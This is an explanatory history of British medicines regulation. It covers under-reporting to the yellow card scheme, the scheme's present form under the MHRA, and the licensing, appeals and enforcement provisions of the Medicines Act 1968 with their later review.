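The green forms made it possible to check how many suspected reactions doctors left off yellow cards. In the *British Medical Journal* in 1998, Martin, Kapoor, Wilton and Mann looked at ten new drugs for which general practitioners had marked 3,045 events on green forms as suspected reactions. The same doctors had reported 275 of them, or 9 per cent, on yellow cards, although the official advice for these black triangle drugs was to report every suspected reaction. In 2006 Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in the journal *Drug Safety* and found that a typical reporting system missed 94 per cent of reactions.

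Inman listed seven reasons why doctors failed to report suspected reactions, which he called the seven deadly sins. Doctors assumed that any drug on the market must be safe, feared being sued, felt guilty about having harmed a patient, wanted to save their cases for a paper, did not know how to report, were embarrassed to pass on a mere suspicion, or could not be bothered. Hospital specialists are more tempted than general practitioners to save cases for publication, because specialists see more of the same disease and have more to gain from a paper. Hospital doctors can also easily assume that someone else on the team, or the patient's general practitioner, will send the card.

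The best evidence on hospital specialists in TSO's review concerns HIV. In the mid-1990s the doctors who treated it were using new drugs that companies had tested on few patients, yet they reported few suspected side effects. They were giving several drugs at once, which made it hard to tell which had caused a reaction, and they worried about naming patients with a stigmatised disease. In November 1997 the regulator gave them a special form that did not identify the patient. The regulator received 207 reports in the next seven months, up from 112 in the previous seven. The old card had evidently discouraged some reports, though publicity for the new form may account for some of the rise.

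Convenience also helped increase reports, which rose in 1986 when general practitioners' prescription pads began to include the card. Reports also rose in areas with a regional centre, where hospital pharmacologists taught colleagues about the scheme and told them what had happened to their reports.

Officials have repeatedly considered requiring doctors by law to report suspected reactions. A working party set up after the withdrawal of the arthritis drug benoxaprofen (Opren) decided in 1983 against both compelling doctors to report and paying them to do so. Metters's review came to the same view in 2004, because other countries had tried compulsion without getting more reports. Their experience supports Powell's argument in 1963 that a statute could add nothing to doctors' willingness to report. However, he also assumed that doctors would be willing, which proved wrong for most reactions.

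The scheme can still do its main job with a small fraction of cases, as long as there are enough to form a pattern. TSO lists 14 important problems that the cards helped to identify between 1995 and 2003. Four led the authorities or the manufacturer to stop sales, at least for a time. Two of these involved cisapride, a stomach drug that disturbed the heart, and kava-kava, a herbal remedy that damaged the liver. The other ten led to new warnings, lower doses, closer monitoring or narrower use. The list is a selection of successes and cannot show how many dangers the scheme missed, but it suggests that when the cards help to identify a problem, the usual result is a change in how doctors use the drug.

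### The scheme today

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) now runs the scheme, which no longer relies on doctors and dentists alone. Coroners joined in 1969, hospital pharmacists in 1997 and nurses a few years later. The 1983 working party wanted to keep refusing reports from patients, and patients and carers could not take part until 2005, according to Testing Treatments, a website on medical evidence. YCC Wales, the scheme's Welsh centre, found that they have since become the largest group of reporters in Wales, with 1,159 reports, or 30 per cent of the total, in 2024–25.

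Anyone can now make a report, according to the government's page *Report a problem with a medicine or medical device* (2014). Reporting is still voluntary for patients and health professionals. But *FOI 23/426* (2023), the MHRA's reply to a freedom of information request, confirms that the law requires companies to report serious reactions to their drugs.

The scheme now covers more products too. MHRA (2026) invites reports on medicines, vaccines, herbal and homeopathic products, e-cigarettes and medical devices, as well as on defective or fake products. As in 1964, nobody needs to prove that the product caused the problem. Since 2000, doctors have identified the patient on the card by a reference number, initials and age instead of by name.

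In 2024–25 MHRA staff assessed more than 101,000 reports of adverse drug reactions, or over 1,900 a week, about twenty times the number in the busiest weeks of the first year. The increase does not by itself mean that drugs have become more dangerous or doctors more conscientious, since many more people can now report and many more products are in use. Dunlop's committee published nothing like MHRA's *Yellow Card interactive Drug Analysis Profiles (iDAPs)*, where anyone can look up the suspected reactions to a particular drug about a month after the reports come in.

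There is still no general figure for how many suspected side effects go unreported. When an MP asked in March 2026 about myocarditis and pericarditis, two kinds of heart inflammation, the junior health minister Zubir Ahmed answered that the regulator had no estimate of under-reporting for either, because reporting varies too much with the product, public interest and media attention (Parallel Parliament, *Heart Diseases*, 2026). Inman and Vessey had the same difficulty with the pill and solved it by seeking out and counting deaths.

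Recent reforms have mostly made reporting easier. Almost all general practices can now send a report from their patient-records software, and every National Health Service web page about a medicine or vaccine links to the scheme. In its results for 2025–26, MHRA announced that it had finished rebuilding the scheme's computer system after several years' work, and that it planned closer links with the NHS App, which patients use to manage their care. It is also collecting genetic data to study why some people develop inflammation of the pancreas on the new weight-loss and diabetes drugs, a reaction that yellow cards can bring to its attention but cannot explain.

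In October 2026 the regulator published a strategy for the years to 2030. It plans to simplify reporting further and to use artificial intelligence (AI) to find safety problems earlier (Marshall, 2026, *Regulator to use AI for earlier safety signals and overhaul patient information*). The regulator had already used AI during the COVID-19 pandemic to cope with the volume of reports. Faster analysis will do little to find problems with products that people seldom report on, and in November 2026 the regulator's chief safety officer, Alison Cave, acknowledged that reporting rates for medical devices were low.

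## The Medicines Act 1968 and compulsory licensing

By 1967 the voluntary scheme had the full support of the drug industry, doctors and pharmacists, but the government still planned to replace it with a law. The Dunlop Committee agreed, writing in its report for 1965 that the arrangements should become permanent in law, although the lack of legal powers had not hampered it because manufacturers co-operated. Kenneth Robinson, still Minister of Health, quoted this to the Commons when he opened the main debate on the Medicines Bill in February 1968, as Hansard records.

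### Why ministers legislated

The committee was satisfied only with the work it had agreed to do. Fitzgerald's doctoral thesis, *The Regulation of Medicinal Products* (1998), lists three matters over which the committee said it had little or no control: the labelling of medicines, whether they worked, and any drug that had been on sale before 1964. The committee gave the example of bromides, which doctors had used for years and many people thought harmless, although regular use could slowly poison a patient. Even full co-operation from the companies would not have brought bromides before the committee. According to Hartley and Maynard, critics of the voluntary scheme pointed out that no one licensed or regularly inspected the factories that made medicines.

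The government set out its plans in a White Paper in September 1967, arguing that legal backing "would give greater reassurance" and should wait no longer. The gaps in the committee's remit are a better reason for an Act of 136 sections than reassurance alone.

Robinson also wanted to reverse the old rule that anyone could sell a medicine anywhere unless it was on a list of restricted substances. The Bill made the pharmacy the normal place to buy medicines. Other shops could sell only those on a "general sale list" of products reasonably safe to sell without a pharmacist's supervision.

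Powell had predicted in 1963 that experience of a voluntary scheme would help Parliament write a better law. Robinson, who had criticised the scheme from the opposition benches, now said that a Bill introduced four years earlier would have been "a less good Bill". He thought the Dunlop Committee had shown the need for flexibility. He promised that officials and companies would continue to talk as easily as before, with the formal procedures in the background, and said there was no reason for decisions to become slower.

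Most of this flexibility lay in how Robinson planned to run the Act rather than in its wording. Maurice Macmillan, who replied for the Conservatives, supported the Bill's aims but objected that Parliament was enacting a text, and that the present minister's intentions would be irrelevant to how a later one used the powers. He particularly disliked the inspectors' powers to enter premises.

Robinson had also received a report from the Sainsbury Committee, which had studied the drug industry's relationship with the National Health Service. The committee recommended an independent Medicines Commission that would advise on licences and carry out some functions itself, including controlling advertising. Robinson accepted most of the committee's aims but kept the decisions with ministers because they, unlike a commission, had to answer to Parliament.

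### Who decides, and what needs a licence

The Bill became law on 25 October 1968. Section 6 of the *Medicines Act 1968* made the health and agriculture ministers the licensing authority and allowed any one of them to act for all. In practice, civil servants in the health department's Medicines Division did the work on human medicines.

Two layers of experts advised ministers. Section 2 created the Medicines Commission, whose members had to include people with experience of medicine, veterinary medicine, pharmacy, chemistry and the drug industry. Dunlop became its first chairman in 1969. Section 4 allowed ministers to appoint specialist committees. In 1970 they set up the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised on new drugs and took over collecting adverse reaction reports. Robinson had promised to consult the interested bodies until he had a list of members acceptable to all of them.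 This probably helped keep the industry's goodwill, but it also gave companies a say in who judged their products.

The Act controls a medicine at each stage between the first trial on patients and the pharmacy.

| Permission | What a business needs it for | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial certificate | Supplying a medicine for a trial on patients | 31 |
| Product licence | Putting a medicine on the market, or importing it | 7 |
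| Manufacturer's licence | Making or packaging medicines | 8 |
| Wholesale dealer's licence | Selling medicines wholesale | 8 |

Section 19 required the authority to consider a product's safety, its efficacy for the company's proposed uses, and its quality, meaning whether each batch would match the specification. Efficacy was the main addition, since the Dunlop Committee had considered it only when it affected safety. Robinson explained that the authority would weigh safety and efficacy together, which gave the force of law to the Cohen Sub-Committee's principle that the acceptable risk depends on the disease.

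The authority looks at the premises, the equipment, the supervisors' qualifications and the records when considering a manufacturer's licence. Under section 23, even a licensed manufacturer cannot make a drug for sale unless the drug has a product licence.

A licence lasts five years unless the authority renews it. Section 28 allows the authority to suspend, revoke or change a product licence on listed grounds, such as false information in the application, a breach of the licence's terms, or evidence that the product is no longer safe or effective for its stated purpose. The Dunlop Committee, by contrast, could only advise a company to withdraw a drug and, if the company refused, warn doctors and hope they heeded the warning.

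Section 44 of the *Medicines Act 1968* gives the authority a right to information that Powell had lacked. It can ask an applicant for more evidence and put off a decision until the evidence arrives. After granting a licence, it can demand information from the holder if there is reason to think the licence may need changing or withdrawing. A company that knowingly gives a false answer commits an offence.

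Under section 45, magistrates could impose a fine of up to £400 on anyone who sold a medicine without the necessary licence. A higher court could impose a fine with no stated limit, up to two years in prison, or both.

The controls on advertising are in sections 92 to 97. Robinson thought one of the most important was that advertisements and what company representatives told doctors had to agree with the product licence. The authority could therefore limit the uses a company promoted and make it mention a serious side effect. In 1958 Distillers had decided for itself what to claim about the safety of Distaval.

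### How a company could contest a refusal

Under the Act, officials could not refuse to license a new drug on grounds of safety, quality or efficacy until they had consulted the Committee on Safety of Medicines. If the committee doubted that it could recommend the drug, it had to tell the company and offer it a hearing, or the chance to reply in writing, before giving any advice.

If the committee still advises refusal, the authority must send the company the advice and the reasons. The company then has 28 days to take its case to the Medicines Commission, again in person or in writing. The Commission reports to the authority, which must take the report into account but does not have to follow it.

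An authority that wants to depart from the Commission's advice must offer the company a further hearing before a person the authority appoints. That person cannot be one of the ministers' officials unless the company agrees, and the company can insist on a public hearing. The authority makes its decision only after this step, and it must give reasons for a refusal.

After that the company can go to court, but only to argue that the authority exceeded its powers or did not follow the required procedure. Robinson explained that the judges could quash the decision but could not grant the licence themselves. The application would go back to the authority, which would decide again.

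These protections against arbitrary refusal are strong, but only the company has them. The same sections give no hearing to a doctor or patient who thinks the authority is about to license a dangerous drug.

Robinson said he would be "most disappointed" if companies used the procedure more than very rarely. The Committee on Safety of Medicines dealt with 55 appeals in 1977, against 350 applications for licences and trial certificates, according to Fitzgerald's figures. The Medicines Commission held only five hearings that year, so most disputes evidently ended before reaching it. By 1987 the Commission was dealing with 12 hearings and 12 written cases.

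Ministers rarely had reason to use the final hearing. In 1972 Michael Alison, a junior health minister, told an MP that the authority had referred every substantive application for a new product licence to the committee and, subject to appeals, had followed its advice (Hansard, 1972). In practice, the law made the experts' judgement binding on companies, though ministers remained formally responsible for it.

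### What the Act left out

Section 20 of the Act forbids the licensing authority to refuse a licence because a product costs too much, or to set its price as a condition of the licence. The Sainsbury Committee had wanted doctors to receive information about prices, but Robinson said this was a matter for the National Health Service and did not belong in a law about safety.

A new drug also did not have to be better than existing ones, because section 19 required the authority to ignore whether another product would work as well or better. Most new drugs were slight modifications of old ones, as Cohen had told the Lords, and the Act did not keep them off the market if they were safe and did what the company claimed.

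The exception is that, when considering safety, the authority may ask whether another drug that works at least as well would be safer. It could therefore refuse a sleeping pill that damaged the nerves if equally effective pills did not.

The Act did not cover trials on healthy volunteers either, because section 31 defined a clinical trial as one on patients. Volunteers therefore had less official protection than the patients who took a drug after them. Robinson told the Commons that manufacturers often gave a new substance to volunteers first, to see what the body did with it, and did so on their own responsibility.

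### Licences of right

The licensing system began on 1 September 1971, nearly three years after the Act became law and more than eight years after the Cohen Sub-Committee called legislation "urgently required". The Medicines Commission admitted in its first annual report that it had grown impatient, and blamed the delay on the amount of preparation and consultation.

Thousands of medicines were already on sale, and officials could not have examined them all before the starting date. The Act therefore gave their makers licences of right. A company had to show that its product was on the market before that date and that doctors, pharmacists or the public had known about it. It did not have to meet the tests in section 19. If the authority raised no objection within three months, section 27 required it to grant the licence.

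In a June 1971 Commons debate, Alison described this as a duty (Hansard, 1971). The Act allowed ministers to charge fees for exercising a "power", but lawyers doubted whether that included a duty. Without fees for licences of right, the companies launching new products would have paid for the whole system in its first years. Ministers needed a second, very short Act to correct the wording.

The authority issued 39,035 licences of right, and in the early 1970s most licensed medicines had not passed any test. The authority could demand information about a product with a licence of right at any time, even without a reason for concern, and could revoke the licence if the product proved unsafe. The Act also allowed it to apply the ordinary tests when these licences came up for renewal after five years, but tens of thousands would have been due at about the same time.

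In 1975 ministers appointed a Committee on the Review of Medicines to work through the old products. European law required the review to finish by May 1990 and exempted some classes, including homeopathic products.

| Review of old products | Number |
|---|---|
| Licences of right issued | 39,035 |
| Eligible for review | 34,139 |
| Applications for a full licence | about 6,300 |
| Full licences granted | about 5,300 |

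Fewer than one in six of the eligible licences became full ones. The committee explained that companies had dropped many products because they were outdated or sold too little to justify the effort, and others because they could not answer its questions. Fitzgerald does not give a figure for each group, so it is unclear how many of the dropped products were dangerous or useless. Some were certainly a risk. In 1983 the committee was still expressing "surprise and concern" at finding substances well known to be toxic in products that had been on sale for years.

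The full review of existing medicines had to wait, because completing it before 1971 would have held up the controls on new drugs. But the review took until the 1990s, and during that time a company with an old, untested medicine had an advantage over one that had to prove a new medicine safe.

### Enforcement

The prosecutions that Fitzgerald lists from 1975 onwards mostly concern businesses that imported, sold or packaged medicines without a licence. In August 1976 Liverpool magistrates fined a company £100 for five illegal imports and five illegal sales. In 1992 a man who had sold an unlicensed product called "Delta Te" as a cure for cancer and AIDS was fined £350. Some penalties were much larger, such as the £115,000 in fines that a pharmacist received at the Old Bailey in 1980.

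Fitzgerald thinks the fines were generally too low for such serious offences, and the "Delta Te" case supports this view. For a large manufacturer, however, losing a licence was probably a greater threat than a fine. The company could not legally sell a drug without a licence, and losing one could cost it far more than any fine a magistrate could impose.

### Was the law an improvement?

The Act had critics from the start. In 1971 Hayhurst asked what purpose it had apart from "finding employment for swarms of lawyers and civil servants". Hartley and Maynard argued that a regulator has little reason to stop asking for more tests because it does not pay for them. The company pays, and it also loses part of the period in which its patent keeps competitors away.

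A 1980 survey of major drug companies found that complying with the Act had taken money, staff and time. The companies had an obvious interest in saying so, but some independent evidence supports their complaint about clinical trials. The Committee on Safety of Medicines dealt with 172 applications for clinical trial certificates in 1973 and only 64 in 1977. This could mean that companies were taking their trials abroad, as the industry claimed, or simply that they had fewer drugs to test. Soon afterwards, the government exempted suitable trials from needing a certificate, which greatly shortened the delays.

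Hartley and Maynard did not put a value on the lives and injuries the Act might have saved, because they thought this too complex and controversial. Their study can therefore show that the Act was expensive, but not whether its benefits justified the expense. Their case for considering a return to a voluntary scheme, which would presumably have been cheaper, is also weakened because they had no measure of how much protection patients would have lost.

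Ministers appointed N. J. B. Evans, a former deputy chief medical officer, and P. W. Cunliffe, who was about to retire as head of ICI's drugs business, to review the control of medicines. Their *Study of Control of Medicines* (1987) concluded that the Act had "stood the test of time well" and that none of its 54 recommendations required a new Act. It was much more critical of the office that administered the Act. Important new drugs were waiting as long as two years on average for a licence, when the European Community allowed 210 days. The Dunlop Committee had usually decided within three months.

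Part of the difference was unavoidable, since applications had become more numerous and more complex. But Evans and Cunliffe found that the delays did not make the assessments more careful. Patients waited longer for useful drugs without being any safer. The Medicines Division had about 300 staff, of whom 165 were administrators and only 24 were doctors. Its computer database was almost unusable, it had no effective way to track its paper files, and experienced doctors and pharmacists kept leaving for better pay in industry. Robinson had promised in 1968 that a statutory scheme need not be slower. The scheme was slower, more because of poor management than because of the Act itself.

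William Asscher, who chaired the Committee on Safety of Medicines from 1987 to 1992, thought his committee took too much of the blame. In a 1990 article that Fitzgerald quotes, he wrote that officials handled more than 90 per cent of the work without consulting the expert committees. They consulted the committees about new products, proposed refusals and cases where they were in doubt, but could recommend other licences themselves. The press nevertheless attributed every decision to his committee and blamed it for "delays it did not cause". His account fits what Evans and Cunliffe had found.

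Evans and Cunliffe also recommended that the industry pay the full cost of licensing, up from about 62 per cent. The industry's trade association had told them companies would accept higher fees in return for more senior staff. In 1989 the government replaced the Medicines Division with the Medicines Control Agency, which from 1993 managed its own finances and got most of its income from licence fees. This gave the regulator money to hire people, but also made it depend on the companies it was supposed to control.

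In January 1995, regulations implementing European rules replaced the 1968 Act as the legal basis for licensing most medicines, and existing product licences became "marketing authorisations". The Human Medicines Regulations 2012 now govern the licensing of human medicines, and the MHRA grants the authorisations on behalf of ministers.
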